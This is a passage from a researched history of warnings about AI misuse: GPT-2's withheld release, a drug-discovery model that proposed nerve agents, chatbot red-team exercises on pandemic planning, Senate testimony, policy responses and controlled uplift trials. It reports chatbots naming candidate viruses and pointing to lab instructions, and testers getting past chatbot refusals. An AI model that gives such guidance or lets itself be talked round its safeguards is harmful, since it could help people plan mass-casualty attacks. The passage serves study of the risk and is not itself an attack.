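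Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected far more capable models within a few years, and thought the field should get used to holding things back while the stakes were low, even if it looked like a joke. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar system. OpenAI's staff wanted to draw attention to the technology's risks before Google presented it as a product.

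The critics were therefore right that the announcement was partly for show. But according to Cameron, it was aimed at other AI researchers, and staff expected a bad reception, which would make publicity a less likely motive. Cameron had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status and raising money that year. It could easily have wanted both to reach other researchers and to attract publicity.

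Shevlane noticed that any laboratory withholding a model would have trouble avoiding the charge of hype. A model is worth withholding only if it can do something new, and researchers also win credit for new capabilities. When OpenAI warned about GPT-2, its rivals took the warning as a claim to a breakthrough. Progress in the field usually came in small steps, which made it hard to say where danger began. One researcher mocked OpenAI with the words "So it's dangerous now," pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

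### Copies, and the people who held back

Staged release could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made one of the copies and announced in June that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that more dangerous systems were coming and that laboratories needed a habit of caution before they arrived. Leahy immediately decided not to publish.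 His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

Despite OpenAI's decision, two graduate students at Brown University put a full-sized copy of GPT-2 online in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Google, which wanted people to train large models on its own chips, also gave the Brown students free computing. Shevlane estimates that restraint by OpenAI and the groups that followed it kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for four to seven months.

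Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated but held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues who had considered the question. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and did not release it, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Risk became a reason to limit publication mainly in organisations that had both a reputation to protect and the authority to block a paper. Company managers had that authority, and companies employed lawyers and policy staff who worried about the risks of publishing, while universities had little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

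### Why others refused

Some of the researchers Shevlane interviewed saw a trained model as knowledge, and thought knowledge was good for the world on balance. The most senior researcher at one large company could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane objected that a model is also a tool, which anyone who downloads it can use even though its makers seldom understand what goes on inside it.

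Other researchers accepted that their work might do harm but denied that they could prevent it. A doctoral student in Canada expected everything he did to be "pretty harmful", but carried on because somebody else would do it if he stopped. A professor pointed out that a person can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and thought that society, rather than the inventor, decides what a technology does. Shevlane thought this view was convenient for inventors. Training a large model cost far more than adapting a finished one, so whoever paid for the training had an unusual degree of control until they released the model.

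The strongest practical argument for release was that researchers who could not study models like GPT-2 would have no defence when an adversary built one. Rowan Zellers, who held this view, led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news, and programs to detect its output. His team at first kept its largest model off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked, after doing little more than searching for their names online. Another researcher replied that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against the bomb. Both could be right, because a text generator can help to detect its own output, while other dangerous technologies may not help people defend against them.

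Withholding the full model also encouraged the copying that OpenAI wanted to prevent. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own versions when they could not get adequate access. The paid online service for GPT-3 later eased this problem by letting outsiders experiment with a model without holding a copy of it.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that some users discussed misusing GPT-2 but none seemed to be doing it. These users showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by May. The team thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

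A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a study at Cornell, another partner, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

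These findings support the sceptics on GPT-2 itself, though not conclusively. OpenAI could monitor public forums but not intelligence services, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. For the first six months, only a few groups had a full-sized version to misuse. The monitoring suggested that few people had yet used such models for propaganda, although the experiments showed that they could.

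*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some people still recommended staged release after the dispute over GPT-2, but that it depends on keeping the unreleased version secure. Stability AI had tried something similar with its image generator in 2022, and the model leaked after 12 days.

By June 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision that month and compared forecasting AI to trading shares, where someone may be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. In April 2026, after the user surprisetalk reposted a 2019 article about GPT-2 on the forum Hacker News, a commenter counted the episode among OpenAI's many exaggerations.

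## The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents

The warnings of 2018 and 2019 dealt mainly with hacking, propaganda and spam. In March 2022 a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* presented the first widely noticed evidence that AI might help someone design a weapon of mass destruction. Two of its four authors, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The other two were Filippa Lentzos, who researched science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, who worked at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

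Spiez Laboratory helps run a conference every two years where scientists and arms-control officials discuss how new research might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The laboratory asked Ekins, the company's chief executive, to speak in 2021 about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Ekins supposed the organisers had picked him for his work on predicting toxicity. He told WRAL TechWire, a local technology news site, that misuse was "the last thing on my mind".

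### Six hours on an old computer

MegaSyn, the company's software, proposes new molecules and scores each one on properties predicted from data on known compounds. It normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For the conference, Urbina and Ekins had it reward toxicity instead, and steered it towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. It produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included VX and other known warfare agents, none of which were in the model's training data. The software also predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

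The two scientists were surprised by how little effort this took. Urbina told Chemistry World that at first they could not think how anyone could misuse their work, but saw how within five minutes of discussing it. In the commentary they called themselves naïve. They had spent decades trying to keep toxic molecules out of medicines, and even projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about weapons. When Urbina looked for guidance on the ethics of machine learning in chemistry, he found almost none, though papers on new language models sometimes gave more than a page to misuse.

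Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown there could be a threat.

### What the authors held back

Ekins described the publication in a post on his website, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* The authors first offered the commentary to *Science*, which did not take it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* reviewed it over several rounds, and the journal and its reviewers asked the team to remove many details, although the team had used only public data and widely available software. The authors never shared the molecules, though some people emailed to ask for them. The journal published the commentary early by mistake, and the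 authors found out when blogs began to discuss it. Ekins attributed part of the attention to timing, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and people were already worried about chemical weapons.

Governments also took an interest, and the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lentzos hoped the work would be a starting point for new policy. The authors proposed a code of conduct for companies, better ethics training and a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be designing poisons. They also wanted developers to offer risky models through a controlled online service, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. That approach had grown out of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which many AI researchers had ridiculed three years earlier.

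### How much a predicted poison proves

Chemists' most basic objection was that the toxicity was only predicted. Urbina accepted that the list must contain false positives, but thought there was a real possibility that something on it was more potent than VX. The best evidence for this view is that the software generated known agents that were not in its training data, and whose effects others had measured long before. But this is weak evidence about the rest of the list. If 50 of the 40,000 molecules were known agents, for example, the other 39,950 might be mostly deadly or mostly harmless.

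There is also a statistical reason for caution. A program that searches for the highest predicted scores will find molecules whose scores are overestimates as well as molecules whose scores are accurate. Errors are more likely when the molecules differ from the compounds the model learned from, and the authors' own analysis showed that these molecules differed considerably.

Some commentators compared the experiment with the industry's record on medicines. In a column for The Japan Times (2022), Lisa Jarvis wrote that AI had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drug, and so was unlikely to invent new kinds of chemical weapon. Chris Bassil, a medical and doctoral student, made a similar argument in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. The comparison is only partly fair, because a poison only has to do harm, while a drug must help patients without poisoning them.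 Still, Chris von Csefalvay pointed out in a rebuttal on his blog, *A different shade of grey* (2022), that toxicity is only one of the things weapons designers need. MegaSyn took no account of most of the others.

Some coverage left out that the molecules' toxicity was only predicted. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare, introduced them as weapons at least as toxic as VX. Bassil complained of "doomsday headlines" and quoted one writer who imagined an attack unlike any seen before.

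### Whether anyone needs a new nerve agent

Existing nerve agents are already terrible, so new ones might add little danger even if the predictions were right. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs for *Science*, thought that anyone who wanted to cause havoc would save a lot of trouble by using an existing one, The Japan Times reported. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World that it was unclear whether more toxic compounds would make any qualitative difference. Aum Shinrikyo's attack fits this argument, since the cult used an agent that German chemists had discovered in the 1930s.

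The conference's organisers largely agreed. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) called the experiment a wake-up call but noted that attackers would find it easier to use known agents than to work out how to make new ones. They cited M. M. Blum's piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", on this point. They added that a new molecule would not create a legal loophole, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. Invernizzi co-wrote both this assessment and the original commentary, so at least one of the people who raised the alarm also accepted much of the argument against it.

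The objection applies most strongly to terrorists, who have little reason to experiment when a known agent would work. A government with a weapons programme might be more interested in new agents. Von Csefalvay accepted that a new agent with certain unusual properties would appeal to an attacker, but argued that the software of the time could not find one.

### The distance from a design to a weapon

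The researchers had not checked whether anyone could make the molecules. Von Csefalvay wrote that no model could reliably judge this, and that many promising drugs had failed because nobody found an affordable way to produce them in quantity. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose interviews with weapons scientists support much of the argument from tacit knowledge, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would help to produce a weapon.

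"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" acknowledged that people would still need some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, but argued that automation and commercial laboratories were making the later steps easier. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought generating so many candidates so fast could still speed up weapons development, though neither side had tested its view.

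In his post, Ekins responded to people who questioned the value of the exercise because the team had made nothing. He said that finding VX again was enough validation and a good place to stop. Companies that use AI to find drugs are under pressure to make the molecules it generates and show that they work, and he worried that some might lack the ethical check that had stopped his own team.

A responsible company could hardly have measured the molecules' toxicity, since that would have meant making suspected nerve agents. This explains why the team lacked the toxicity evidence its critics wanted, but it does not make the warning any better supported. The team could, however, have used existing software to estimate how many of the molecules were practical to make, and it chose not to.

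### An obvious trick

Specialists disagreed about what to conclude from the ease of the experiment. Von Csefalvay called it "trivial genius", because anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program built to avoid toxicity can also seek it. On this view, the tools had been open to misuse for years with little resulting harm, and new rules would burden honest scientists while doing little to stop a determined adversary. Shahar Avin, who had co-chaired the workshop behind the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, also thought the idea obvious, and told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock surprised him more than the result. He considered the experiment a natural red-team exercise, and thought that the company's coming up with it so late showed how far behind the field was in considering misuse.

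Both men may be right about the point they emphasise. An obvious idea gives attackers little that is new, so publishing it probably did limited harm. Many people building these tools also appear never to have considered it. The authors made this second point their main one, and Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to it that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, published in the same journal.

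### How it differed from the warnings about chatbots

The best-known warnings about chatbots came a year later and were instead about people without training, who might get useful advice from a language model. MegaSyn gave no advice, and its users were experts who could already program it and interpret its results.

Unlike most earlier warnings about AI, this one also began with a demonstration rather than a forecast. Specialists changed their own product and reported what happened. This makes the basic finding hard to dispute, but the experiment had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift or marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kovac's remark that good chemists had long designed new molecules without AI suggests that a comparison would have mattered.

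Critics had seen OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as boasting, but they could not easily accuse this company of the same. Urbina and Ekins stressed that their tool was ordinary and that hundreds of other companies could do what they had done. They also feared that the story would damage their industry's reputation. Still, the company got publicity, and a seller of drug-discovery services might benefit from seeming to have powerful software.

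In March 2023, when public attention was on ChatGPT, three of the four authors and Max Brackmann of Spiez Laboratory extended the warning to proteins. In *There’s a ‘ChatGPT’ for biology. What could go wrong?* (Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023), they found no sign that misuse had been considered in the papers describing two new protein-design models. They called this a "déjà vu moment" and thought that a harmful purpose might be harder to spot in a protein than in a small molecule. They reasoned by analogy and ran no new experiment. By 2026 concern about biological design had extended to whole genomes, after scientists used AI to help design viruses that infect bacteria, as *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* noted.

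### Its use in arguments in 2025 and 2026

Scientists still cite the experiment often, and some now describe more precisely what it showed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug design, concluded that it showed how easily people can redirect such a tool, and left open whether the molecules were toxic. The review added that the hazard lies in the redirection and does not depend on the toxicity. This slightly overstates the point, because a redirected tool that produced only harmless molecules would threaten nobody. The size of the hazard therefore depends on how accurate the tool's predictions are.

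Others have used the experiment in arguments about chatbots, where it fits less well. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) discussed it alongside research on whether language models increase biological risks. It said that making such agents takes expertise, controlled materials and equipment far beyond most non-state groups, but warned against complacency. The journal version, published in 2026, said that general-purpose AI was gradually overcoming these barriers, and cited MegaSyn as an example of AI making dangerous chemical knowledge easier to reach. The experiment only weakly supports that claim, since MegaSyn was a specialised tool and its users learned nothing from it about how to make a weapon.

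In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) treated design as one step in a chain that also includes manufacture, testing and use. They classed Aum Shinrikyo as a group with moderate resources, well below a state, and aimed their proposals at people at or below that level, because a government could probably rebuild any data that others withheld. They proposed blurring the most sensitive entries in chemical databases so that models trained on them would make worse predictions about dangerous compounds. In tests on artificial data and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this made predictions less accurate in the regions they had marked as sensitive. But drug companies use toxicity data to keep poisonous compounds out of medicines, so blurring the data too much could put patients at risk.

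## The chatbot warnings of 2023: an MIT class, a White House briefing and a Senate hearing

ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Some biologists and AI companies soon warned that people without training might learn from a chatbot how to start a pandemic. The best-known warnings of 2023 were a classroom exercise at MIT, a box of test tubes at a White House briefing, and the Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had a part in the first two, and Anthropic had a part in the last two, so the three warnings were not fully independent.

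### One hour in a classroom

Esvelt had warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology, in which scientists redesign organisms at the genetic level. He conceived the exercise for an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", and Emily Soice of the MIT Media Lab helped to supervise it. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described it that June in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*

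The class split into three groups of three or four people, made up of students without a scientific background and some instructors. Anyone with graduate-level training in science did not take part. Each group had an hour and one computer to question GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic.

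By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that specialists already considered possible causes of a pandemic. They had also outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, directed the students to published laboratory instructions, and described gaps in DNA suppliers' checks on their customers. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but this did not delay the students for long.

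The chatbots also suggested that someone without laboratory skills could pay others to do the work. This is relevant to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument from tacit knowledge, because a customer might not need to learn the skills. But the students did not try to hire anyone, so the exercise did not test whether a real laboratory would have taken the job.

In their abstract, Soice and colleagues predicted that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Later in the paper they qualified this, writing that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was an especially likely choice for a deliberate one. One would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but only scientists could hope to make it, and the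 other three might not spread well enough. They blamed the chatbots' failure mostly on how little the public knew about which viruses would work, rather than on weaknesses in the models, so they worried more about the next dangerous virus scientists might describe than about the four on the list.

The exercise had no comparison group of similar students who spent the hour with only a search engine, so there is no way to work out how much risk the chatbots added. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour. They had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most people would. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and said they had published it because the results worried them.

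The class also did not test whether the answers would have worked. The chatbots overlooked one major obstacle to making one of the viruses. The authors spotted it because they knew the field, but a novice relying on the same answer would probably have discovered it much later, if at all.

Esvelt ran another exercise that November with 20 students and PhD-holders from technical fields, this time to see how much a model without safeguards would help. It also had no comparison group using only the internet. According to slides he showed California legislators in 2025, none of the participants thought to ask about paying someone else to do the work, whereas the students without technical training had.

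The paper proposed that outside specialists test any model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, and that developers leave the most dangerous publications out of their training data. The authors estimated that these publications made up under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The paper also proposed that every supplier of synthetic DNA be required to check its orders. Esvelt was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such checks, but biosecurity specialists had been asking for them since long before ChatGPT.

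### The box of test tubes

Before the MIT paper came out, Esvelt had helped take the warning to the White House. In April 2023, according to the Bloomberg podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a man carried a small black box containing ingredients for a biological weapon into a secure building next to the White House. A chatbot had given him the recipe.

The man was Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing AI models for biological risks since February, initially at Anthropic's request. The two main press accounts differ on how he came to have the box.

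Bloomberg told the story in a 2024 feature, which the chemist who blogs as Chemjobber (2024) quoted in *Biological weapons from AI?* In this version, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government as he saw fit. To make the point vivid, he asked Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA for a pathogen that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had suggested. Claude had also given advice on buying it. Casagrande then put together the box, which was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen test tubes.

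Dance's 2026 *New York Times* article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, described a larger role for Esvelt. It reported that he had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen and received accurate instructions. Esvelt filled the test tubes and packed the box himself, and an unnamed colleague took it to the meeting.

The accounts agree that Esvelt obtained the material, that a colleague took it to the White House, and that nobody had assembled it into anything infectious. The colleague was evidently Casagrande. Both men may have consulted chatbots, which would explain why one account mentions Claude and the other ChatGPT, but the accounts conflict over who packed the box. Anthropic's part seems to have been to commission the testing and allow the briefing, and neither account credits the company with the idea of the box.

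Casagrande described the testing at some length but did not mention the box in the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he prepared for a Senate forum that December.

Chemjobber scoffed, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists," and said Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant and claimed he could assemble a virus from that. The comparison goes too far, because scientists can reconstruct some viruses entirely from their genetic material, which nobody can do with a steak. But Casagrande showed the officials only that the materials could be bought. Turning them into a virus would have taken skilled laboratory work, and the buyer was one of the country's leading genetic engineers.

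The purchase was worryingly easy. In a later test, Esvelt found that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from a dangerous virus to a customer with no evident reason to want it. This serious weakness exists whether or not the customer has used a chatbot.

### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He divided the risks of AI into short-term ones, such as misinformation; medium-term ones, which he expected in two to three years; and long-term ones, such as AI systems escaping human control. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, especially those involving biology.

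The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) bases its warning on six months of research that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that some of the steps in causing harm with biology required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that the AI models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models of two to three years later, he saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI could fill in all the missing pieces. Many more people might then be able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

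Amodei gave the senators few details of the research but offered any of them a private briefing. He said the officials already briefed had all found the results disquieting. The written testimony contained no test questions, model answers or scores, so readers had to take the finding on trust. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because a list of questions that a chatbot answers well could help an attacker. But it could have published overall scores at much less risk.

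Casagrande's statement in December supplied some of the missing details. He did not say outright that he was describing the same study, but the dates and the client match. His team, some of whom had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus as well as a postdoctoral scientist could.

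The team also tested versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the study's timing was unusual, because a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and a year later models that could truly help with misuse might already exist.

This comparison is the best public evidence for Amodei's extrapolation. In his testimony he relied on a more general argument, that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling about every year. At the slow end of these ranges, the product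 grows about 5.7-fold a year, or 32-fold in two years. At the fast end, it grows 20-fold a year, or 8,000-fold in three years. These figures don't measure how much better a model will become at a particular task in biology. Anthropic needed results like Casagrande's for that, and those covered about one year of progress.

The forecast became less cautious during the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei omitted the condition about safeguards from his opening statement. Later he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than saying there is a substantial risk. Near the end he told Senator Josh Hawley to think of "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had suggested at the start that the most severe biological dangers might be less than two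 years away. The next day, TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported alarm in both parties, under a headline that mentioned human extinction.

Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026. Even with these dates, the forecast is hard to score, because Amodei did not say how large a "substantial" risk was. He was predicting what AI systems would be able to do, so the absence of a known mass-casualty attack by July 2026 does not refute him. Companies also added safeguards, as he had asked in his written testimony. The Graham-Talent commission's forecast of terrorism had a similar escape clause. The fairest test of his forecast is whether models without safeguards could supply the missing knowledge by mid-2026, and whether that would have been enough to let more people make a weapon.

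### The executive order and what survived of it

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, three months after the hearing. It covered many subjects, including copyright and jobs, but gave biology a prominent place. Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including any on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Until officials set other limits, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

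The order's definition of a dangerous model included models with safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its chatbot to refuse. The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the Energy Department had to build tools for testing models.

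The most concrete biological measure required federal officials to write standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Scientists with federal grants would then have to buy from suppliers that followed them. In CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, the Georgetown researchers welcomed a safeguard that experts had recommended for nearly two decades. They also pointed out that it would not cover a lone attacker without a federal grant, the kind of person the chatbot warnings were about. In November, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government quickly assess whether the executive order was enough to deal with the gravest biological risks. Esvelt and two MIT colleagues, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, sent advice on carrying it out. They wanted tests that imitated a range of possible attackers, and rules for biological design tools as well as chatbots.

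The warnings probably influenced the order, though it is hard to say by how much. Bloomberg reported that the test tubes had alarmed White House officials, and the order required companies to report test results of the kind Amodei had described to the Senate. The DNA measures had a much longer history, and AI may mainly have given officials an occasion to adopt them. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

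President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the duty to report test results. But a new order in May 2025 renewed the DNA measures' condition on federal grants, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The new order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, required officials to revise or replace the Biden-era standards within 90 days and to add ways of enforcing them. In July 2026 the administration stopped federal funding for certain high-risk biological research and set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The new policy did not call for banning AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

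### Whether the chatbots added anything

Critics most often objected that the chatbots had repeated what anyone could already read. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) made this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article sponsored by the US State Department. Filippa Lentzos had helped to raise the alarm in 2022 over the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents. She and her co-authors accepted that chatbots might make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to get, but they thought much of it, perhaps all, was already available to anyone with above-average internet search skills. They cited British intelligence experts who in July 2023, the month of Amodei's testimony, had compared AI to an extremely junior analyst, a comparison that soon went out of date.

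Like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they thought that practical skill was the greater obstacle, and argued that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if making such weapons were easy. They called the risk from AI "hypothetical" and complained of headlines suggesting that anyone could make sophisticated weapons. They were right that the MIT class could not support those headlines, but a little unfair to call it a "thought experiment", since the students really did put questions to the chatbots.

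Early in 2024, *AI Biorisk*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected to the secrecy around Anthropic's evidence. It argued that the public deserved to see the evidence because policies proposed on the strength of such claims would have dramatic effects on open-source AI and on science. The writer also doubted that a model trained on the internet would produce new scientific insights. Chemjobber suggested that would-be attackers use university libraries, and suspected that the warnings were motivated by a wish for publicity. Others soon made the same charge against AI companies in general.

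The people who gave the warnings had partly conceded the point about public information. Soice and colleagues wrote that the chatbots found the same published instructions an expert would choose. They claimed that a novice would not have known which to choose, or whom to ask when something went wrong. OpenAI similarly described the main risk from GPT-4 as information that was public but hard to find. In the same way, a librarian who knows boilers could save weeks for someone trying to repair an old one from manuals in a large library, even if every necessary page is on the shelves. How much such help matters depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether the person has the practical skill to follow it.

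Amodei had gone further when he told the Senate that some of the missing knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks. Nobody outside could check this without seeing the questions. Esvelt later described a model that had designed a toxin using a fact of biology he did not know and could not find through Google. The example appears in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), his slides for the California legislators. It answers the objection better than anything in the MIT paper, but the toxin's potency was only an estimate, as it had been for the nerve agents proposed in 2022.

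Casagrande was the most open about the limits of the evidence. He told the Senate forum that his questions could not show whether a chatbot knew enough to enable an attack, or whether an attacker would do better with a chatbot than with a search engine or a library. Nobody had run a large enough comparison to find out. He responded to concerns about the models' errors by saying that errors were becoming rarer with each generation and that people would get better at using chatbots.

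The first controlled trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024, found that chatbots gave people no significant advantage. Esvelt told the legislators in May 2025 that the small effect had "(arguably)" been real at the time, and attributed it to the models' frequent errors and the users' inexperience. He thought models had since improved. He also defended speaking publicly about dangerous answers, and in April 2026 he shared some of his own chatbot conversations with the *New York Times*. The Star carried the same report as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). It said that he and other scientists worried about giving attackers a road map but hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

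In the 2025 slides, Esvelt expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate. That meant between May 2026 and May 2028, a period that began just before Amodei's forecast period ended.

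## The trials of 2024 that found little or no effect

The first two experiments of the kind Rocco Casagrande had found missing appeared in January 2024, a month after his statement to the Senate forum. One came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government, and the other from OpenAI. Neither found a statistically significant difference between people who had only the internet and people who also had a language model. Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, worked on both.

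### Fifteen teams at RAND

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon play attackers. The researchers worked in 15 teams of three for seven weeks, and each could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Every team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and had to write a plan for a biological attack.

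The main comparison involved 12 of the teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, meeting for two days to discuss disagreements before they settled on final scores. RAND multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root, which lowers the score of uneven plans. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while one with two scores of 3 gets 3.

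Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a language model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The chat records help explain the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but checking its answers took time. RAND was therefore testing the companies' safeguards as well as the models' knowledge, and it did not include a model without safeguards.

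Three extra teams also had language models. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. These teams most resembled the untrained people in the warnings of 2023, but RAND had no similar team without a chatbot to compare them with. The third team was expert at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored highest. Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, and concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a language model. The team's score may be too high, because only four experts judged its plan, and they did so without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

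### A hundred people and GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial with shorter tasks. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, but the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

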